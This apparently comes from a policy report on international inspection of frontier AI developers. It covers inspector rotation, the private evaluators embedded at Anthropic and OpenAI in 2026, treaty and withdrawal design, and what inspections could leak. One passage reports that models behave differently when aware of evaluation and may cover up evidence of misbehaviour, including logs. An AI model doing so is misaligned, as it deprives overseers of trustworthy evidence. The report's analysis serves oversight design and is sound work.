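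In an AI inspectorate, the United States would be in Iraq's position, admitting foreign inspectors while unsure whom they work for. It would have some reason to worry, because an inspector who returns to a government job after six months at OpenAI will have colleagues who want to know what OpenAI is building. Paying inspectors from a common budget and banning private reports to their home governments would help while they are on site, but would help less in the year after they leave.

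One remedy is to have inspectors analyse results at the joint office between visits. The joint office would then need a much larger budget, and the national institutes would lose some of their best people entirely. Another remedy is to let inspectors go home between visits but limit what they may discuss to the published report and the reports every government has received. This would be cheaper but harder to enforce.

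### What rotation is for, and what it costs

Rotation is meant to prevent two problems. The first is capture, which can happen without bribery. Inspectors who stay with the same company for years make friends there, start to see its habits as normal and may hope for a job. The second is that if one country supplies most of the inspectors, the others may suspect that the findings serve its interests.

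Rotating inspectors less often could solve both problems. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which conducts the convention's inspections, generally limits its staff to seven years' service. Its inspectors switch teams and visit many sites, but they don't return to a national ministry every few months.

A worked example gives an idea of the cost. Suppose there are five developers with three inspectors at each, or 15 posts. Each inspector spends six months on site and then twelve months off, so works on site for a third of the time:

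15 posts ÷ (6 ÷ 18) = 45 people

Ten governments would therefore supply four or five people each, but a new institute might not have five people who can do this work. If the host state refused one nominee in ten, the governments would have to nominate 50 people in total.

Since each post changes hands twice a year, there would be 30 arrivals a year, each requiring a visa, a security check and time to learn the job. If a newcomer needs a month to become useful, a sixth of every stay is spent learning, which is like leaving two and a half of the 15 posts empty. Staggering arrivals would help, because if one of the three inspectors at each developer leaves every two months, the other two can teach the new one. Longer stays would help more. Twelve months on and twelve off would cut the roster to 30 people and arrivals to 15 a year, though each inspector would have twice as long to get comfortable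 with the developer.

Rotation also increases the number of people who know a company's secrets. A permanent team would have three people at each developer, whereas the 45-person roster sends nine through each developer every 18 months. The total stays at nine per developer, apart from normal turnover, if inspectors always return to the same company. If they move to a different company each time, all 45 will have worked at all five developers after seven and a half years.

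Moving inspectors between developers therefore protects better against capture but puts secrets at greater risk, and Anthropic already puts secrecy first. It keeps model architecture from METR's team because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Sending inspectors back to the same developer, for no more than three or four visits in total, seems the better compromise. The changing mix of nationalities and colleagues would still provide some protection against capture.

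Three inspectors per developer may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that even six could not audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He noted that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with rotating staff (quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). This is one vendor's opinion, but the concern is reasonable, and it applies more strongly to a team of three that also has to teach newcomers. Six inspectors per developer would mean 30 posts and a roster of 90.

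### The private evaluators of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He also promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company to check whether it follows its stated safety practices. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported that the evaluators would have direct access to employees and would publish without Anthropic's editorial control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

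The arrangements since then vary a good deal:

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Some categories closed, including model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer | May speak only to authorised employees |
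| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run, then monitoring | First phase covers that run only |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | May not publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. NDTV reported that it is developing three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level need permission to publish. Those at the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute in public. METR's team has the deepest level of access. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. The team keeps its work from other METR researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

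OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

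Transluce, one of the four, says its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the voluntary programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise. That conclusion is hard to dispute. The next stage may be better, since Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week Transluce pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

An international inspectorate can learn most from the rules on Apollo's interviews with OpenAI employees. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from office gossip, but it can also let the company keep an employee's warning out of a report. OpenAI chooses which employees are authorised to speak to Apollo, although Apollo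 can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Government inspectors should be able to choose whom they interview and speak to them in private.

Redactions are a harder problem. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the decision in comments quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The case shows that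 even a cooperative company will remove a lot of evidence when it could help competitors in this way. McCandlish also said that the review was separate from the promise to admit resident evaluators, so it doesn't show how Anthropic will treat their reports.

Government inspectors could partly avoid this by writing two reports, a full one for a few cleared officials in each participating government and a shorter one for the public. Under a similar agreement with OpenAI, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public will get a redacted version.

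None of the evaluators is known to answer to a foreign government. Apollo Research and Faculty, the Accenture business that will also evaluate Anthropic's models, both started in London, but that does not entitle the British government to their findings. Foreign governments get whatever the evaluators publish.

The funding is also private. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work directly, although it said the long-term funding "should come from pooled or government sources". METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Governments that want inspectors could reasonably start by offering that pooled funding, since funders can ask for the evaluators' full reports.

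### What inspectors can't count or seal

Nuclear inspectors mostly check quantities. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb. A plant declares how much it has, and inspectors measure it and put seals and cameras on the stores. If four kilograms leave one room and do not arrive in another, the totals don't match and someone has to explain the difference.

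A model's weights can be copied while the original file stays in place. A seal on a server shows that nobody has opened it, but not that nobody has copied the file. Inspectors can take a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They can use it to confirm that the model they tested is the one the company released, but not to prove that no other version exists.

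A model's weights don't fully determine what it can do. The same weights may fail a task one week and succeed the next because someone has given the model better tools. Further training can also remove safeguards quickly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which training on ten examples, with less than $0.20 of computing, broke a commercial model's safety training. Unlike a measured quantity of plutonium, a model's abilities can change after inspection, so an inspector's finding applies only to one version in one configuration.

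Models can also react to the inspection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI which found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. METR has warned that AI systems may start to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, which could include the logs inspectors rely on. Inspectors would therefore need records that the developer's agents cannot edit, and should compare how the model behaves in tests and in ordinary internal use.

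Inspectors can count some things at an AI developer, such as chips and the hours they run. Gomes proposes hardware that certifies what a chip is running, as part of an international system similar in function to the IAEA. With such chips, inspectors could compare a company's declared training runs with what its machines actually did, the closest equivalent to a nuclear material balance. But Gomes acknowledges that older chips and the scale of the system are problems. Until such hardware is common, resident inspectors will learn more from people and records than from counting, so their expertise matters more and frequent rotation does more harm.

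### How the host state could end inspections

In an agreement on inspectors, the host state could promise foreign governments a month's notice before access ends. If it broke that promise, those governments would have little warning. Inspectors on site might hear of a coming restriction early, but their confidentiality rules could forbid them to pass it on. Another order like June's would stop a foreign inspector's work the same day.

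Rotation also gives the host state a way to withdraw without announcing it. If it stopped approving new inspectors, every post would be empty within six months. Letting inspectors stay until their replacements arrive would delay this only until their visas ran out.

Inspections under New START also ended gradually. Both sides paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, complaining that Western sanctions and visa rules kept its inspectors from travelling. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Inspections did not resume before the treaty's term ended in February 2026.

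When Russia did this, it also lost the right to inspect American bases. An AI inspectorate would lack that symmetry, since most of the governments sending inspectors have no frontier developer for Americans to visit. The main consequence for the United States of expelling inspectors would be diplomatic. Sending home officials from ten countries would attract much more attention than cancelling a few AISI logins, and it would be awkward for a government that had publicly approved every one of them. Iran faced the same problem in 2023 and still barred inspectors it had approved.

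If access ended, the foreign governments would keep more than they would after losing a bilateral agreement. At any time, 30 of the 45 people on the roster are at home, where the host state can't expel them. All 30 have worked inside a frontier developer within the previous year, so they know which records exist, how the company runs its tests and what questions to ask when access returns. The governments would have few documents, because managed access keeps nearly everything on the company's machines. The joint office should therefore have each inspector write down test methods and unanswered questions every month, in a form the developer has already cleared to leave the building.

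## Founding an agency by treaty

A host state could treat an agreement on rotating inspectors as a political promise and drop it. A treaty would make the promise a legal obligation, and could give the work to a permanent organisation with its own staff. No treaty yet entitles an international body to test frontier models. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions. The best-known would mostly monitor computing or national regulation, so a foreign government would not learn from them what a particular American model can do.

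### What each proposal would let an agency see

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. Its assessors would check whether a country had written the international standards into law and could enforce them. In one version, countries would have to license training runs above roughly 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the companies running them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The organisation would monitor companies itself only if their own government asked it to. Trager and colleagues expected technical secrets to spread if an international body scrutinised the most advanced developers. Under this scheme, Britain would learn whether American regulation met the standard, but not whether the latest American model could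 plan a cyberattack.

Certification also needs a common standard. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that these governments cover much the same subjects but with quite different systems. Only the EU and South Korea choose which models to regulate based on a property of the model itself. Assessors could work around these differences by judging results, as the Financial Action Task Force does when it rates countries on 11 outcomes in fighting money laundering and terrorist financing. The United States would probably fail any standard that required mandatory licensing, which its June executive order disclaimed.

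Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four kinds of institution. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, as the UN's climate panel does for climate change, but would not test models. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, through methods ranging from self-reporting to data centre inspections. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced systems and distribute them. An AI Safety Project would give researchers computing power and models to study, following the example of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

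The Safety Project comes closest to what safety institutes do now. But it would get its models through agreements with developers, so its access would be no more secure than AISI's. A Collaborative that trained its own models, at enormous cost, could test them without anyone's permission, but it would still know little about the models that companies were selling.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an International AI Agency that would grow in five phases. In the first, national safety institutes would evaluate a new generation of models. In the second, the Network would develop ways to share information and data, and in the third, governments would agree common safeguards at the regular AI summits. In the fourth, the agency would start to monitor compliance, at first by comparing companies' promises with what they had published,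 and later with cryptographic checks for undeclared training runs. The fifth would bring trial inspections of data centres, perhaps checking a few randomly chosen chips for tampering with the monitoring. Belfield suggests that the agency's auditors might eventually run tests there too. Until then, the national institutes would do the testing and would need the same permissions as today. By late 2026 they had finished the first phase and were partway through the second, since the Network shares methods but has no arrangement for unreleased models.

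Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop progress towards AI that far exceeds human ability, because they think it could cause human extinction. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. They would learn a great deal about how companies used their computers, but the plan does not include measuring what finished models can do. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out an earlier draft moratorium, based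 partly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Monitoring training is a less reliable guide to a model's abilities than it used to be. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that developers can add capability while a model is in use, for example by letting it reason for longer or try many answers. A capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in a model that works this way. An agency that counted only training operations could therefore underestimate the second model's abilities.

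| Proposal | What the body would examine | Would it test what models can do? |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | National laws and regulators | Only for states that ask it to monitor their companies |
| Ho and colleagues: Governance Organization | Compliance with standards | Not necessarily |
| Ho and colleagues: AI Safety Project | Models and ways to make them safer | Yes, if developers agree |
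| Belfield | Companies and data centres | Possibly, in the last phase |
| Scher and colleagues | Chips, training runs and research | No |

A government that wants an agency to test American models would have to combine ideas from several sources. It could base the agency's legal right of access on that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and use the safety institutes' tests.

### The right of access in national law

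The agency could quickly sign contracts with developers, but these would give it nothing that AISI lacks. A right of access under the treaty and the host state's own law takes much longer to get. But it would give developers a legal duty to admit the agency, so they would have to break the law to comply with an informal request like the one the White House made in September. Under a voluntary agreement, they can comply without breaking the law.

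A host state can narrow its obligations when it writes that law. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states to refuse challenge inspections, but in 1998 Congress passed an implementing law that lets the president deny an inspection he decides may threaten national security, and the United States remained in the convention. Parties to an AI treaty should therefore agree on the main clauses of the national law before they sign, and attach them to the treaty. One clause should exempt the agency's tests and staff from the Export Control Reform Act, so that the Commerce Department could not lawfully apply a letter like June's to them.

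The treaty must also define which models it covers. A threshold in training operations is easy to check but has the weakness that Ansari describes, and the members would have to keep changing it. A parity rule would avoid this by entitling the agency to any version of a model that the host state's own institute receives, on the same day. Nobody would need to define a frontier model or update the rule. But the host state could reduce foreign access by testing less or by moving its tests to another department. The treaty could guard against this by applying the rule to all the host state's agencies and guaranteeing a minimum, such as access to every developer's most capable model each year.

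### Members, board and votes

An agency's purpose determines which countries it needs. The proposal by Scher and colleagues needs both the United States and China, because they estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A testing agency would not stop anyone from training new models, so it could start with the United States as its only host state, plus a few governments that want access.

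Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, given general antagonism, Chinese anger at chip export controls and Western fear of espionage. Ho and colleagues warn that a small club, though quicker to decide, may struggle to bring in other countries later. An agency without a host state could not provide access to frontier models. Similarly, none of the 95 signatories to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has such weapons.

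Most international agencies have a board that makes decisions between meetings of all members. The IAEA's board reserves seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, as judged by the previous board. Trager and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI, with seats passing to new countries as their capabilities grow. To keep powerful states interested, they also mention permanent seats, votes weighted by a measure such as national income, and decisions by consensus. Scher and colleagues would start with a council of only the United States and China, arguing that a few parties can change the rules quickly.

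Deciding by consensus would be a poor choice for a testing agency, because the host state could block any test it disliked. A better arrangement would give the host state a guaranteed seat and a vote on the budget and general rules, but start tests automatically when a developer finishes a covered model. The board could stop a test only by a three-quarters vote, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States would be less willing to join on these terms, but if it insisted on a veto over each test, the other members would gain little beyond what a memorandum could give them.

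### Staff, money and findings

Trager and colleagues suggest that the governing body elect staff for limited terms, with regional quotas. Quotas would make the agency more acceptable to countries without AI developers, but they would also make hiring harder, because few people anywhere can test a frontier model well. Ho and colleagues propose that researchers from AI companies hold dual appointments in their Safety Project. That could work in a research centre, but it would create a conflict of interest in an agency that judges developers.

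Staff of international organisations normally have immunity from legal action over their official work. The agency's testers would need it, because one who sent results from California to the agency's headquarters abroad might otherwise violate American export rules. The host state will worry that immunity protects spies. Usually, the head of the organisation addresses this by waiving immunity when it would obstruct justice, and the treaty could set a deadline for that decision.

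A host state can also weaken an agency by not paying its share of the budget. The United States stopped paying its 22 per cent share of UNESCO's budget in 2011, after the organisation admitted Palestine, but remained a member until the end of 2018. Suppose an AI agency had a budget like AISI's, about $80 million a year, and the United States owed the same share. If the United States stopped paying, the agency would lose $17.6 million a year, and the other members would have to pay 28 per cent more to cover the loss. A reserve equal to one year of the largest contribution would give them time to adjust.

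The members must then decide who sees the results. According to Trager and colleagues, only a few IAEA staff see the intelligence that governments share with it, those staff sign non-disclosure agreements, and a government can brief the director general in private. An AI agency could protect developers' secrets in the same way and send members only its conclusions. But AISI learns much more than that from its own tests, and members could not check the agency's work from conclusions alone. As in pooled testing, every member could receive the scores and main findings, while experts from two members, chosen by lot, reread a sample of the full logs at headquarters.

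### Disputes and sanctions

A dispute about access needs to be settled within days, because the developer may release the model before it is resolved. The treaty could set up a standing panel of three arbitrators with ten days to decide, and require the developer to continue the test in the meantime. Appeals could go to the International Court of Justice, where cases usually take years.

A ruling against the host state may achieve little. In 1986 the International Court of Justice decided that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua. The United States refused to comply, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to do so. The IAEA refers serious violations to the Security Council, so an AI agency with the same procedure could not count on any sanction against the United States or China, which both have vetoes there.

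Trade sanctions do not depend on the Security Council. Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries and might also refuse to export advanced chips to them. Aviation has a similar system, in which the US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards and can stop airlines from countries that don't from flying to the United States. Trager and colleagues would require each country to write the AI trade restrictions into its own law before being certified. Sanctions would then follow automatically, and a government that wanted to avoid them would have to persuade the others to change the rules.

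An access treaty could borrow this approach by suspending the certificate of any country that blocked a test. If the United States were suspended, American companies would lose sales abroad and have a reason to lobby for access. The threat works only if members are willing to do without American AI, which would hurt their own businesses. Trager and colleagues also warn that if one key market left, others might follow and the system could weaken. Under Belfield's version, only compliant countries could import chips. That puts pressure on countries that buy chips, but the United States is one of the few that control their supply.

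### The right to leave

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the general rules on leaving treaties. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American officials accept much of it as customary law. Finke (2026) quotes three of its articles in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

Article 54 allows a state to leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Under Article 56, a state can leave a treaty with no exit clause only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give at least 12 months' notice. North Korea tried in 1997 to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause. The UN replied that it could do so only if every other party agreed.

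Under Article 62, a state may rely on a fundamental change of circumstances to leave a treaty only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke thinks the most likely case for a treaty limiting AI is a country outside it gaining a realistic chance to overtake the members. This argument would be weaker against an access treaty, because foreign testers would have the same rights whoever was ahead. A host state might instead argue that AI had become far more dangerous than anyone expected. The drafters can prepare for that argument by stating in the treaty that the parties expect rapid and unpredictable progress. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to leave a treaty on dams in the Danube, partly because advances in environmental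 knowledge had not been completely unforeseen.

A host state would be less likely to sign a treaty that had no exit clause, and more likely to break it later, so leaving the clause out could protect foreign governments less than it seems to.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a weak exit clause. Article X lets a state withdraw if, in its own judgment, extraordinary events related to the treaty have put its supreme interests at risk. The state must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. (Finke's survey gives six months, but the treaty's text has three.)

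North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after the IAEA had asked to inspect two sites that North Korea had not declared. That June it suspended its withdrawal, one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, on the grounds that only one day of the old notice remained. It complained of hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. Finke notes that many parties still don't recognise the withdrawal. But North Korea had already expelled the inspectors in December 2002, and it tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, so the legal dispute made no practical difference.

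An AI treaty could avoid some of this. A suspended notice should lapse, so that the state has to start again from the first day. Full access should continue until the last day of the notice period and cover models that developers finish during it. The treaty could also require the board to meet within two weeks of any notice and hear the reasons in public. None of these clauses would have stopped North Korea from expelling inspectors, but they would have left no doubt that it was breaking the treaty.

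### How much notice

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from a treaty that caps the computing used in training. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre build so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when the work began would be free of the cap by the time the outsider finished. Finke places four months at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010.

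Finke would limit the notice period for the benefit of the state that wants to leave. An access treaty would not cap training, so the host state could wait out a longer notice period without falling behind a rival. It might still want to act quickly if it caught a tester stealing secrets. A separate clause could let it exclude that person at once, without suspending the agency's access.

The value of notice also depends on how fast models replace each other. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that models spent a median of about seven weeks at the top of its capability index. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice. At that rate of turnover, 90 days would cover about two leading models:

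90 days ÷ 49 days per model ≈ 1.8

| Notice period | Where it comes from | Leading models covered |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Chemical Weapons Convention | About 2 |
| 4 months | Finke's recommendation | 2 or 3 |
| 6 months | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 | About 4 |
| 12 months | Paris Agreement on climate change | About 7 |
| 2 years | Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | About 15 |

These figures are rough because a median doesn't show how much the time at the top varies, and developers might delay releases until the notice period ended. Two more models would give an institute time to finish its tests and warn its government about the current generation. Twelve months would also give governments time to negotiate a replacement or build up their own testing of open-weight models.

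### If the host state leaves anyway

One objection to a treaty is that the United States could later leave it, and presidents have left treaties without a Senate vote. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice, and it has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice.

No treaty clause can bind a powerful state forever, but the interruptions of 2026 lasted only 18 days in June and about 40 in the autumn. If the United States had been required to give its partners 90 days' notice, and had complied, both disputes would have ended before the partners lost access. An administration that could not suspend access quickly might have given formal notice instead, and then found it embarrassing to withdraw. But it would have had to explain its decision to every member, which officials avoided doing in September.

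A long notice period can also outlast a government. Under the Paris Agreement, a country could not give notice of withdrawal for the first three years and then had to wait another year to leave. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it remained a party until November 2020, and the next president rejoined within four months. The rule kept the country in the agreement, but the administration stopped carrying it out. An AI agency could likewise still have a right of access to models after its logins had stopped working.

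The host state can break the treaty, as North Korea did when it expelled the inspectors. If ordered to cut off the agency, an American developer would probably comply the same evening, whatever the treaty said. But it would have a better case in court than Anthropic had in June, because it could cite an American law requiring access. Leaving the treaty would not repeal that law, because only Congress can repeal it. Congress could weaken this protection by making the law expire when the treaty does, so foreign negotiators should look for such a clause.

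A treaty therefore gives much more notice of withdrawal than a memorandum does, as long as the host state respects it; otherwise there may be no notice at all. Withdrawal would also have worse consequences for the host state, since it would break a formal commitment to every member at once. How much worse depends mainly on whether the treaty ties access to trade.

If the agency keeps its records at a headquarters outside the host state, as the IAEA does in Vienna, its members would still have years of results and a trained staff after a withdrawal. The treaty could also let the agency keep testing models it has already received. Similarly, under the IAEA's statute, a state that leaves the agency must still honour its separate agreements with it. Members would be unwise to close their national institutes once the agency opened, because they would need those institutes if the agency lost access.

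### The years before an agency opens

Trager and colleagues hoped in 2023 that governments would settle the structure of the organisation they proposed within six months of a global summit. Governments met at Bletchley Park that November, but the organisation still did not exist three years later. Belfield expected such institutions to take years or decades to set up.

The IAEA was set up quickly for a treaty agency. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and its statute took effect three years and eight months later, in July 1957. An earlier US plan, for an Atomic Development Authority, had failed in 1946 when the Soviet Union rejected it. The IAEA's first safeguards were modest and covered only research reactors and small power reactors, as Belfield notes. The agency had no model agreement on full inspections until 1972.

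The Chemical Weapons Convention took far longer. Governments set up a working group on it in Geneva in 1980 and opened the treaty for signature in January 1993. It took effect in April 1997, and inspections began that June, 17 years after the working group first met. An AI agency that governments proposed in January 2027 would open in about August 2030 if it took as long as the IAEA, or in 2044 if it took as long as the convention. If a new model took the lead on Epoch's index every seven weeks, about 27 models would have done so by August 2030.

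A treaty's rule on entry into force can delay it by years. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 countries, and the United States ratified only four days before it took effect. The treaty banning nuclear tests instead required ratification by 44 named countries. It opened for signature in 1996 and had still not taken effect 30 years later, partly because the United States and China had not ratified it. An AI treaty that required US ratification could be delayed in the same way, but one that took effect without the United States would have no American models to test.

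The drafters could avoid this by letting the treaty take effect after, say, five ratifications and starting each host state's duty to give access when it joins. The organisation preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty has worked in roughly this way since 1997, and runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations although the treaty is not in force. An AI agency could hire staff, agree its rules on secrecy and practise on open-weight models before any host state had ratified.

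## Estimating what each design could leak

All four designs give people outside the company unpublished information about a model. How much harm a leak could do depends on what information they have. The likelihood of a leak depends largely on how many people have access to the information and the number of places where it is stored.

### What could leak

| Material, most harmful first | Who could use it | Access that exposes it |
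|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone with enough computers to run the model | A copy of the file |
| Training methods | A developer or state with its own chips and engineers | Information about training, source code, conversations with staff |
| Ways round safeguards | Criminals and other attackers, until the developer blocks them | Queries to a model with its safeguards on |
| Knowledge of a dangerous capability | Attackers choosing what to try, and rival states | Queries with safeguards reduced, or fine-tuning |
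| Unreleased test results | Competitors and investors | Unpublished reports, or any test before release |
| Commercial plans | Competitors and investors | Work on the developer's premises, and sometimes just the date of a test |

Weights rank first because a thief can use them at once. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, points out that whoever holds the weights can run the model and train it further without doing any research. The developer can't update or switch off the stolen copy.

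Someone who steals training methods still needs chips, data and engineers, but can use the methods in every later model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A developer whose methods are a year ahead therefore needs only about a third of the computing its rival needs to reach the same performance, and a leak would wipe out that advantage. For a state with plenty of chips, the methods could be worth more than any single model.

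Methods of bypassing safeguards can do damage sooner, but they rank lower because the developer of a closed model can block them once it knows about them. Knowing that a model can take over a company network gives an attacker without the model little more than a hint. Leaked scores and launch dates mostly cost the developer money.

The harm from a stolen login depends on which version of the model it gives access to. If that version has reduced safeguards, the thief can do much of what someone with the weights could, until the developer notices and cancels the login.

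### Why query access does not hand over the weights

With query access, only text leaves the developer's servers, and the weights stay there. Llama 3.1 405B, the open model in the first joint exercise, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Ten million words of answers would take up about 60 megabytes, less than a ten-thousandth of that.

White-box access carries more risk, because the tester learns the model's architecture and might try to copy the weights out in pieces. A developer can slow this copying by limiting how much data leaves its servers. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of AI companies, notes that Anthropic already has such controls. With a cap of one gigabyte a day, copying an 810-gigabyte file would take more than two years.

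Rivals can still use a model's answers to train an imitation of it, a practice called distillation. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect this, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which wants to penalise the practice, concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

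A safety institute's logs could be used in the same way. Britain's cyber tests in the joint exercise of February 2025 produced 130,000 answers. A thief who stole a similar log from a test of an unreleased model would have a set of training examples in a dangerous field. The log would be worth far less than the weights, because a model trained on the answers learns only what they show. But the risk of theft is still a good reason to treat full logs as sensitive, even after the developer has fixed every flaw they reveal.

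### How secure the developers are

The developer holds everything in the table, so its own security sets a baseline. The usual scale comes from RAND, where Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) in 2024, according to the attacker that each should stop:

| Level | Attacker | People, time and budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
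| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, and insiders with less money but more access | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary work | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

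The most capable states can each run more than 100 operations of the SL4 kind a year.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier developers at roughly SL3, which is too low to stop a state. The head of the SL5 Task Force, a group that writes standards for the highest level, gave a slightly lower estimate in a talk called *Security*, saying that most developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and a few had perhaps started on SL4. Both estimates come from outsiders, since companies do not publish their level. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, said in October 2026 that the companies could not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

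Better protection is some way off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May, is a first version of a standard for the top security level. The Task Force hopes developers will be protected against state attacks by 2028, according to the Foresight Institute's profile of the Task Force's senior director, *Lisa Thiergart*.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reported no evidence for this beyond his word. He also complained that the companies vet staff much less strictly than defence contractors do, which is easier to believe because he went through their hiring himself.

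Alper reported for Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few thefts of model weights are publicly known. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, had asked five developers for data on every known attempt. The small number could mean that the developers' defences work better than critics think, or that nobody noticed the successful thefts.

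### Leaks and test failures in 2026

The clearest leak of 2026 involved access to a model. In April Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to about 40 companies. A few members of a private online chat group gained access to it on the day of the announcement, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had a login. The group guessed the model's online location from the names Anthropic had given earlier models. They had learned those names from data stolen from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI systems. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* explains that the people who stole the data had broken into Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool.

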